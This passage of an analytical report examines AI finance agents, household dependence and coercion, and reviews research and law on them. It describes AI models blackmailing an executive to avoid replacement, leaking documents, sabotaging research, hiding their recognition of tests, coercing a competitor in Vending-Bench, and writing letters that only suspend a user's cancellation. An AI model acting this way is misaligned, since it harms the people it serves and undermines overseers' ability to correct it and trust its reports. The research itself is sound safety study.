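| Finding adenomas without AI | None during that examination | No, unless a later examination finds the growth | Nobody |
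| Remembering when bills are due | The bank's list of standing orders | Yes, when a payee sends a reminder | Nobody, apart from small late fees |
| Comparing insurance policies | A comparison site or another agent | Rarely, because the policy still works | The agent's owner, if it earns commission |

The colonoscopy example shows that losing a skill can harm people even when everyone has the same aim. With money, unseen errors and a conflict of interest are worse together than either is alone. If an honest agent sometimes picks a policy that costs $50 too much, the family may still do better than if it chose for itself. If the agent favours the company that owns it, its errors will benefit that company every time, as those of Schwab's software did with clients' cash, and a family that no longer compares policies won't notice.

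Having other agents to switch to limits the damage only if the family can tell when its own is expensive or making mistakes, and a second agent running on the same model might make the same mistakes. The family therefore benefits most from still knowing roughly what it spends, what it owes, what a fair price is and where its money is, so that it can check the agent's work. Keeping up this knowledge takes far less effort than paying 40 bills by hand. Asking the agent to explain one decision a month might be enough to maintain some of it, although nobody has tested this with household finances.

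## Experiments in which AI models blackmail to avoid replacement

A finance agent might also pressure its user without anyone telling it to. The most direct evidence is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published in June 2025. AI models read an invented company's emails and learned that the company was about to replace them. In many runs, the models threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he kept them running.

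### What the models read and did

Each model played "Alex", an agent that handled email for a company called Summit Bridge. Alex could read every message and send its own without approval. In the main version of the test, Alex's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that its new technology chief, Kyle Johnson, planned to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. that day and replace it with a system that shared this outlook. They also showed that Kyle was married and having an affair.

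Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but Claude Opus 4 wrote to him that his wife and the board would receive details of the affair if he went ahead with the wipe. It added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

Anthropic ran this version 100 times on each of 16 models. A second version removed the conflict over goals. The models had no assigned goal, and the emails described the replacement as a better system with the same priorities. The table gives the blackmail rates for ten of the models.

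| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% |

GPT-4.1 made threats only when it had a goal to protect, while the prospect of replacement was nearly enough by itself to make Claude Opus 4 do so. Some models wrote in their reasoning that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted that the new system really had the same priorities, or distrusted Kyle because of the affair. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a drive to survive, poor reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

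In a control version, the emails made clear that Alex would stay and that nobody disagreed with its goals. No model blackmailed Kyle, so knowing his secret was not enough to produce a threat.

Anthropic also tested conflicting goals without a threat of replacement, in a different scenario where a supposed competitor asked Alex for confidential blueprints. Every model leaked them in some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. A company therefore can't rule out harmful behaviour just by assuring an agent that it won't be replaced.

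### When the model thought the situation was real

In another 500 runs, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or in real use. The model concluded that it was in a test in 65% of runs and in real use in 21%, and did not commit to either in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

Anthropic suggests that its experiments may therefore understate how models would behave outside the laboratory. That is possible, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour. The model itself also judged which runs were real, so whatever led it to call a run real could also have made it more likely to blackmail.

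Asking the model whether the scenario was a test seems to have greatly reduced blackmail. Even if the model blackmailed Kyle in every run where it didn't say whether the scenario was real, the overall rate was at most 30%, compared with at least 86% when nobody raised the possibility of a test. The rate was also well below 86% in the runs the model called real.

### Whether the scenario was too contrived

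Anthropic designed the scenario to leave few alternatives to blackmail. Colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive could not be reached, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, argues that such a test shows that models can produce harmful behaviour but reveals little about how often they would do so in ordinary use. It also compares the field with early attempts to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers prompted the behaviour they hoped to see.

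Anthropic largely accepts the point about frequency. It acknowledges that real situations usually offer more options, and that placing the affair so close to the shutdown may have prompted models to use every detail given. It replies that it was looking for failures before they could hurt anyone, and that models preferred ethical options when they had them. The legal scholar Salib (*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, 2025) is not much reassured by this, because companies replace AI models all the time and the models may not expect persuasion to work.

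The researchers may also have wanted a vivid result. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral". This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is another reason not to treat 96% as a forecast. The situation is very different in a household whose agent has no dramatic secret to exploit, no deadline and several ways to raise a concern.

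### Whether the models were only playing a role

*Lessons from a Chimp* also objects to describing the models as willing or intending to cause harm. An actor can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to crime, and a language model can play many parts. On this view, the models resorted to blackmail because they recognised the scenario as a thriller and continued the story.

If the models are playing a part suggested by a thriller-like scenario, they should rarely make threats in situations that don't resemble a thriller. But an agent with a working email account can send a blackmail letter to a real person, who would be in just as much danger even if the agent was playing a part.

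The critique adds that a capacity for harm is less worrying in a fully compliant model, because people can tell it what to do. Anthropic tried this by instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage. The blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, so the instructions helped, but the model was not fully compliant.

### What later training changed

Anthropic's later work partly supports the role-play explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for the behaviour. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In unfamiliar situations as an agent, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters in its training texts. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved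 more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

The researchers then tried several kinds of training, measuring most results as an average over three tests, for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasons for behaving well to the examples reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked just as well, even though the user faced the dilemma in them and Claude only gave advice.

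In another experiment, training a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the drop is better evidence of a general change than it would be if the model had trained on similar scenarios.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training and scored 0% on Anthropic's tests of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues say that even a 0% score does not guarantee safety in untested situations.

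### Results for newer models

*From 8B to Frontier*, an independent replication from 2026, tested 22 models from nine developers. It ran each version of the experiment 100 times and used another AI model to judge the responses. One version added an instruction not to endanger human safety.

| Model | Blackmail rate | With the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
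| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 1% or less |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs without the safety instruction, and Kimi K2.6 in 71%. The behaviour had become rare in the newer models from two companies, but not across the industry. A household may not know which model its finance app uses, and a cheap app could well run on a cheap model such as DeepSeek V4 Flash. One sentence about safety in the developer's instructions could greatly affect how likely that model is to blackmail.

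A model that passes the blackmail test can still fail others. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, never blackmailed anyone but leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the original study's lead researcher and a new team looked for other failures. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged research it objected to in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models did not do so in any of 200 runs. The team had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these figures don't fairly rank the models.

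### What a low rate can show

Newer models often recognise these experiments. In the replication, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test and refused to take part, even when its instructions permitted any strategy. The scenario has also been public since June 2025, so newer models may have learned about it in training. A blackmail rate of 0% could mean that a model would not blackmail anyone, or only that it does not do so in a test it recognises.

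Reading a model's reasoning does not settle whether it recognized a blackmail test as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method for putting a model's internal activity into words. In blackmail tests where Claude behaved well and voiced no suspicion, the method produced phrases such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". These phrases are the method's interpretation, not a direct record of a thought, but they suggest that a lack of voiced suspicion is weak evidence that a model was unaware of the test.

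AI models may be recognising tests more often while mentioning it less. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the research in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion that it was being tested and 4 of the 8 in which it did not. A low blackmail rate is still more reassuring than a high one, particularly after training that did not include the test, but it cannot establish how a model will behave in a family's real accounts.

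### Threats, warnings and disclosures

Claude's message to Kyle was a threat because Claude proposed to cause the harm itself and offered to hold back if he complied. A warning tells someone about a consequence without using it to force a decision. If Claude had instead warned Kyle that important emails would go unanswered during the changeover, he might have kept it running for a good reason.

| What an agent does | Would the agent cause the harm to get its way? | Type of act |
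|---|---|---|
| Tells Kyle to cancel the wipe or it will expose his affair | Yes | Threat |
| Tells Kyle that emails may go unanswered during the changeover | No | Warning |
| Tells Kyle's wife about the affair without first demanding anything | Yes, but it gives Kyle no chance to comply | Sabotage |
| Tells a household that cancelling will stop Monday's mortgage payment, and helps to rearrange it | No | Warning |
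| Tells a household that it will withhold Monday's payment unless they keep it | Yes | Threat |

The sabotage in the third row also happened in the experiment. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Kyle's wife while posing as an automated security system.

Wertheimer's test for coercion also requires that carrying out the threat would leave Kyle worse off than he is entitled to be. This is hard to apply to blackmail, because a stranger who saw Kyle with his lover might be free to tell his wife. Alex's case is easier because Alex had access to the emails to do the company's work, and Kyle was entitled to expect that it would not use them to keep itself running.

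The experiment measured how often models attempted coercion by sending threats. Kyle was fictional, so it could not measure how well those threats would work. Instead of giving in, a real executive might confess to his wife, call a colleague or switch the system off.

Most philosophers think that only people and groups can coerce. Salib argues that a court would treat the models' written reasoning as proof of intent if a human had written it, though he does not claim that the models have real intentions. He suggests that the law may eventually need to impose duties on AI systems themselves. But someone who receives such a threat needs a company that can stop the system and pay compensation, and the law can already impose duties on companies.

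An AI agent has pressured someone outside the laboratory at least once. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack to make him reverse the decision. The attack was retaliation, and also a threat if it implied that more would follow. The maintainer did not depend on the agent and could leave the code out.

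### From a threat to a dependent relationship

Kyle did not depend on Alex either. Alex's leverage was a secret it had just discovered, and it would have lost that leverage once Kyle's wife knew. A laboratory threat like this differs from a lasting relationship of dependence.

A business simulation called Vending-Bench comes closer to coercive dependence. The AI testing company Andon Labs had models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and told them that it would shut down all but the most profitable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports Andon Labs' finding that an early version of the model turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to dictate the competitor's prices.

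The model first created a need and then used it to impose terms, which are the two stages of coercive dependence. Whether this was also coercion in Wertheimer's sense depends on whether the model owed the competitor further supplies. The model arrived at the strategy without anyone suggesting it. But the competitor was another AI agent and the instructions rewarded ruthlessness, so the result doesn't show that a model would treat a customer this way.

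Later models did not improve steadily. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 largely dropped such tactics but Claude Fable 5 resumed them. In its reasoning, Fable 5 planned to profit by "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then earned a record average of $11,182 in the simulation while inventing bids from suppliers. A company that tells its finance agent to maximise revenue from each household would give it a similar incentive.

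### What a finance assistant could threaten

For a household's finance agent, the nearest equivalent of the 5 p.m. wipe would be the family deciding to switch to a rival. The agent might have more to use against them than Alex had against Kyle. Alex learned of the affair from a careless email, but bank records can reveal visits to a clinic, gambling or payments to a divorce lawyer even if nobody mentions them in writing. An agent with write access could also withhold a payment, and the account data would show when that would do the most harm, such as two days before payday with the rent due.

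The family could end most threats about payments by revoking the agent's access and paying the bills themselves. They would have some time to do this, since a landlord or lender is more likely to send a reminder than to act on the first missed payment. The bank's security checks would help less, because they are designed to flag suspicious transfers and may not detect a missed payment.

Revoking an agent's access would not erase a secret it had already copied, but the agent would still need a way to tell someone. An assistant that can only read accounts and reply to its user cannot write to the user's husband. Giving it access to email removes that limit, even if the user only wanted it to find invoices.

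Anthropic recommends that people approve any action that cannot be undone, that developers limit what an agent can learn about the people it deals with, and that they take care before giving an agent a strong goal. This advice would be fairly easy to follow for an agent that pays a family's bills. The agent needs a list of payees, amounts and dates, but not the family's messages or a full record of their spending. An instruction to pay those bills is also safer than one to save the family money at any cost. If the family can cancel the agent's access through their bank, they can do so before the agent can respond.

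## Proposed tests for eroded autonomy

A family that gradually stops making its own financial decisions may not notice the loss, as it would notice a threat over its mortgage payment, so someone has to look for it. AI companies, researchers and lawmakers have proposed tests that could help, although few of them were thinking of household finance. Some tests use people's own views of their reliance, and others examine conversations, the model, the way someone reached a decision or the company's conduct. The most direct test is to switch the assistant off and see what happens.

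### Whether the user would endorse the reliance

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and character that the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic does not want Claude to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as asking for a piece of code without wanting to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

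By this standard, an agent may handle every bill for a family that doesn't want to deal with them, but it should behave differently with a 19-year-old who has said they want to learn to budget.

OpenAI addresses similar questions in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that under the 29 October 2026 version, human agency is one of five core values and models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the document. When a model helps someone compare job offers, it may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes that assumption visible and lets the person correct it. A finance agent could do the same by telling the family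 that it assumes the school comes before the gym.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI wants its models to check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to Anthropic's own document.

Users can ask themselves whether they endorse their reliance, and a company could ask them in a survey. But people's preferences can adapt to their situation, as in Emerson's cost reduction. After five years with an agent, a family may say it never cared about choosing its own insurer, partly because choosing one would now be so much trouble. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that users who have gradually handed over their judgement may be entirely satisfied, and concludes that surface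 consent is not evidence of autonomy.

One partial remedy is to ask people which decisions they want to keep making before they come to depend on the system. If the family wrote in 2026 that it wanted to keep choosing its insurer and says in 2031 that it doesn't care, somebody should find out why. The change may be harmless, since a couple with a new baby can sensibly decide to spend their time on other things.

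It also helps to give people the relevant facts before surveying them, including what it would cost to leave and how much notice the company must give. A family could endorse having an agent pay its bills but object to a clause that lets the company change any term with a week's notice, and a survey that asked only about the service would miss that objection.

In daily use, though, the model predicts what the user would endorse without any survey data from them. The company that trained the model may earn more if that prediction favours reliance.

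### Distortion in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time of the study. The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values, and define one kind of distortion for each.

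| Kind of distortion | What can cause it | What counts as severe | How it could look with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI gives the user a false picture of the world | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | It assures a user that a collapsed share is certain to recover |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | The user does this systematically | A user lets it decide whether a brother deserves a loan |
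| Action | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | The user hands over many of them, in several areas of life | A user has it choose which debts to pay and write every message to the family about them |

It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for distortion. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software grouped and summarised similar cases so that nobody had to read users' conversations without permission.

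The researchers also rated four circumstances that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, vulnerability, and reliance so strong that the user has trouble functioning without it. Higher ratings generally coincided with more distortion.

More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The small model discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

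The potential for severe reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer still. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software. Money was a fairly common subject when people handed over decisions.

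In some conversations, the harm had apparently already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief and usually went on believing it. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The summaries included the phrase "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret something do not always go back and tell the chatbot.

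Sharma and colleagues studied the trend by rating more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards more personal subjects does not fully explain the rise, since the rate also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude 4, but different people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide.

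Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only where people had acted against their values or judgement, often with signs of regret. This is further evidence against using satisfaction to measure autonomy, and it fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer flattering answers.

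Only a company with access to its users' conversations can run this test, although Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions so that other AI companies can repeat it. The test suits advice better than payments, because an agent that silently pays 40 bills produces hardly any conversation to rate. The researchers also rated each conversation separately, so they could not see someone handing a little more over to the AI every month. They deliberately do not count a lost skill as disempowering unless the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge it or act on their values. Forgetting how to pay a gas bill would not count, even if it left a family unable to stop using the company's AI.

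### Benchmarks of model behaviour

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 AI models for six behaviours that support a user's ability to shape their own future. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 requests from imaginary users, and the researchers narrowed these down to 500 varied ones. OpenAI's o3 then marked each answer out of ten, deducting points for particular faults.

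| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Following a user's unusual values instead of steering them towards conventional ones | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Pointing out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Guiding a user who wants to work out the answer | 33.5% |
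| Maintaining social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Asking for missing information that matters | 24.2% |

Models from the same company could do well on one behaviour and badly on another. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. The test for that behaviour used invented users with odd priorities, such as caring more about palindromes than money. A finance assistant needs to be just as tolerant of a family that wants to give to its church before paying extra off the mortgage.

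Newer models did better on some measures and worse on others. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. Scores for asking clarifying questions rose sharply in the latest models from several companies.

The scores also depend on a contestable idea of good behaviour. An experienced user may prefer a quick answer to a clarifying question, and someone with no access to a human adviser may want the AI to act as one. When 468 people marked a sample of the answers, they often disagreed. The o3 model's marks agreed only moderately with the average human mark, though more closely than individual people's marks did. Sturgeon and colleagues call the benchmark a diagnostic tool and advise companies not to train models to maximise the score.

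*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looked for dark patterns, design tricks that steer users against their own intentions. It tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke such behaviour, and three of those models judged all the replies. Dark patterns appeared in 48% of conversations on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Because the prompts were designed to provoke them, these figures do not measure how often ordinary users encounter dark patterns.

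Two of DarkBench's six categories are especially relevant to money. "Brand bias" means favouring products from the model's own maker. It appeared in 29% of the relevant conversations on average, but in 64% for GPT-4. A finance assistant with this bias might recommend its maker's savings account. "Sneaking" means changing the meaning of a text when the user asked only for a summary or a new wording. It appeared in 79% of the relevant conversations. A model summarising a loan agreement this way could leave out the early repayment charge. "User retention" is less relevant than it sounds, because it covers false friendship and not obstacles to cancelling, such as Amazon's Iliad process.

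DarkBench's published scores cover models from 2024 and earlier. The newest models in HumanAgencyBench, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025. Neither set of scores covers an assistant that a household might connect to its bank today.

Both benchmarks also assess a model after a single request. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment with models that researchers had altered to behave harmfully. These models' safety scores fell significantly after the second turn of a conversation, while unaltered models' scores stayed high. A model that becomes harmful only later in a conversation could therefore do well in a test that ends after one reply.

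Anyone with access to a model can run either benchmark, but outsiders normally test the model without the private instructions that a finance company adds. Kran and colleagues could not test those instructions, and Wu's experiment with sponsored flights showed how much such instructions can matter. A regulator trying to detect a hidden commission would need to test the finished product, preferably with realistic accounts and a policy due for renewal.

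### How the user reached the decision

Xu and colleagues propose examining how someone reached a decision, because agreement alone is weak evidence of autonomy. They distinguish two ways an AI system can take over a decision. It can influence the user unnoticed, for instance by presenting one option as the caring choice, or it can do more and more of the user's thinking until the user no longer forms reasons or asks anyone who might disagree. They would check whether the user had real alternatives, had their own reasons and could have disagreed.

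Suppose a family accepts the car insurance policy that its agent preselected. An examiner could ask whether the family saw any other policies and whether it had any reason for choosing this one beyond the agent's suggestion. The examiner could also check what would have happened if the family had said no. The family was free to disagree if the agent would have dropped the subject and shown two other policies, but only nominally free if it would have raised the matter again every evening until the old policy lapsed.

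The hardest test is whether the user's reasons are their own. A person can sincerely repeat reasons that an assistant supplied, and in Salvi's experiment the people whom a chatbot had persuaded seemed as attached to their books as everyone else. One way to check is to show a second group the same insurance policies without the agent's descriptions. If far fewer of them choose the policy that pays a commission, the descriptions probably influenced the first group, whatever reasons its members give. This comparison can reveal steering across many customers but cannot show why any particular family chose its policy.

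A strict version of this test would also classify much ordinary behaviour as eroded autonomy. People buy the same milk every week without considering alternatives, and nobody thinks they have lost their autonomy. The test makes more sense for large or lasting decisions, such as a pension transfer, than for every payment.

The paper is a philosophical proposal without an experiment, and it mainly concerns chatbots that act like caring companions. One of its requirements is that a system should never treat agreement as authorisation. A payment agent could not follow this rule, since it has to accept some form of "yes" before it pays anyone. But it could ask for stronger evidence as the stakes rise, for example by having the user choose between two policies instead of approving one.

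### Whether the user can change direction

A person who controls an assistant should be able to tell it to do the opposite of what they wanted last month. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested whether AI models allow this. In each of 270 runs, one of six models spent ten rounds discussing a fictional manager's decision to remove an employee. The manager then asked for a letter that went against that conversation's direction, such as an offer to take the employee back.

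GPT-5.5 wrote the letter in all 45 of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 and usually asked the manager to explain or reconsider. The other models fell in between. Five of the six models also received the same requests without any earlier conversation and wrote the letter all 130 times, so the earlier conversation caused the resistance.

Of the 197 letters the models wrote, 71 departed from the instruction by including changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies or softer wording. The problem was more serious in a second scenario, where a founder discussed plans to sell a company's shares to the public, then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did this properly. Models withheld the email in 45 runs, and in the other 36 they wrote one that announced only a pause or delay in the sale.

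Yang then tested how 360 Americans reacted to an AI assistant in an invented scenario. They invested $10,000 in a start-up, used the assistant to write a letter supporting it, and later chose to withdraw completely. When they asked the assistant for a cancellation letter, each received one of six scripted responses.

| What the assistant did | Sent a letter | Sent a letter that cancelled the investment |
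|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its opinion first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier work together | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Questioned the decision without citing that work | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Questioned the decision by citing the person's own main reason for investing | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 86.7% | 11.7% |

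Three-quarters of the people who received the substituted letter (45) sent it. Afterwards, 34 of them said they now wanted a suspension, but 11 said they still wanted to cancel. On average, the group thought the assistant had tried no harder to change their minds than people who received the right letter did. Open resistance stopped more people from acting, but those who did act all sent letters that carried out their instructions.

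The scenario had low stakes, and participants may not have cared much about the outcome. Even when the assistant obeyed, 43% later said they would prefer a suspension. They also could not edit the letter, though real users usually can. The result still shows why it isn't enough to ask whether an assistant completed a task. A household could tell its agent to cancel an investment plan, see confirmation that the agent sent the letter, and find out a year later that the plan was only on hold.

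A household can test this by giving an instruction that contradicts an earlier one and checking the result with the bank or the insurer instead of asking the agent. A regulator could do the same with test accounts. However, a refusal is not always a failure. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn, and who was delighted when it later held him to that. A family that sets up a 24-hour hold on large transfers would also want the agent to keep it in place when somebody demands an immediate payment.

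These results also complicate OpenAI's advice to check with users who might regret a request. In Yang's experiment, merely offering an opinion first reduced the share of people who carried out their decision from 88% to 61%. Such a check may be justified despite this effect before a pension transfer, but hardly before someone cancels a streaming service.

### Legal bans on manipulation

Kran and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that push people into unwanted behaviour or impair their free choice. Article 5 of the Act contains two relevant bans, both in force since February 2025. The first covers hidden, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The second covers AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or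 economic situation. Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator has to show that the agent distorted someone's behaviour, but not that the company meant it to. Customers of a finance agent will find it harder to meet the requirement of significant harm. A family that pays $50 too much for an insurance policy probably hasn't been harmed enough, even if the company makes millions from many such families. An agent that steers someone with no savings into a ruinous loan is much more likely to meet that requirement, and could fall under both bans.

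The European Commission's guidelines on these bans, also from February 2025, exclude lawful persuasion from the bans. An agent that openly presents its owner's savings account and explains the interest rate would not breach them. The guidelines are not binding, so the courts will ultimately decide where lawful persuasion ends.

Neither ban covers dependence itself. If a family with a normal income cannot get its list of payees out of a company's system, it is in a weak position, but not because of age, disability or poverty. California's test for undue influence does take dependency into account, though mainly for older and dependent adults.

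China has addressed dependence more directly, in draft rules its internet regulator published in December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, providers may not make inducing dependence a design goal, and they must let users leave easily. The rules would cover companion apps that plead with users who say goodbye, but not an agent that pays bills without any personality, however much a family came to depend on it. A finance assistant that also comforts users about their debts would come closer to being covered.

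Unlike surveys and benchmarks, legal tests can draw on a company's internal documents, because an authority can demand them. The FTC learned from such documents how Amazon judged its cancellation process. But legal tests can be slow, and the settlement for Schwab's clients came years after their losses.

### Switching the assistant off

The tests so far infer dependence from what people say, what models do or what companies intend. A household could observe its dependence directly by turning its agent off for a month and recording how many of the 40 payments it missed, how many hours the agent's work took and which decisions it could not make.

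Ding, Wang and colleagues give a reason for such a trial in *Combodied Agents* (2026). They argue that the usual measures of an AI agent show whether it finished the task, but not how much understanding and judgement the person retains after repeated use. They accept that people may delegate routine, reversible tasks almost completely, as long as they can still choose, refuse, correct and recover.

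A careless trial could leave the family without home insurance, so the family should first set up essential payments, such as the mortgage, directly with its bank. Someone who is blind or seriously ill may need a gentler version, in which a relative or another assistant takes over. A family could also begin on paper by trying to list all 40 payments, with rough amounts and dates, using only bank statements and memory.

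The month matters, because a trial in June would not reveal that nobody remembers the car insurance due in March. The family should also run the trial without the company's help. If the company supplied a list of payees, the trial would reveal little about how the family would manage in a dispute, when the company might refuse to provide one.

A bad month without the agent doesn't prove coercive dependence, because the family may just be out of practice and still able to hire a rival agent the next day. The family would learn more by spending two weeks doing the work by hand and two weeks using a competitor's agent. If only the manual weeks go badly, the family needs an agent but not this particular one. If the competitor's agent also fails because it cannot get the family's records, the current company has much more power over them.

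Asking the user to explain and reverse one of the agent's recent decisions is quicker and tests something different. The family might pick last month's decision to move $200 into savings, say why the agent made it, and undo it. Someone who can't explain the decision has lost track of the agent's work, while someone who can explain it but can't undo it has lost control. The decision should be cheap to reverse, which a pension transfer may not be.

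Researchers have tried parts of this in other settings. Bauer and colleagues withdrew a machine's help from puzzle solvers, and call centre staff lost a machine's help during outages. Yang's participants tried to reverse a decision, but in an invented scenario. None of these studies took a finance agent away from a household for a month.

Sharma and colleagues found that users with the strongest reliance on Claude worried about reaching their message limits, and some asked it whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user had no working support from other people. These are extreme cases of general reliance, but they suggest that a sudden switch-off could harm the people most likely to fail the test.

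Getting people to complete the trial may also be difficult, since many participants in the early runs of Shen and Tamkin's coding experiment used AI when they weren't supposed to. Families who gave up after a week would probably be the most dependent, so a study that counted only those who finished would underestimate how common dependence is. Researchers should record when and why people turn the agent back on.

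### The tests applied to the 40 payments

The table applies each test to the four versions of the household with 40 payments. In the locked-in version, the company can change its terms at a week's notice.

| Test | Easy to leave | Locked in | Hidden commission | Threat over the mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement on reflection | Finds no problem | Misses it, unless the family knows the exit terms | Misses it, unless the family knows of the commission | Catches it |
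| Ratings of conversations | Finds no problem | Misses it | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
| Benchmarks | Find no problem with leaving | Miss it | May reveal a biased model, but not the company's private instructions | Miss it if the company makes the threat |
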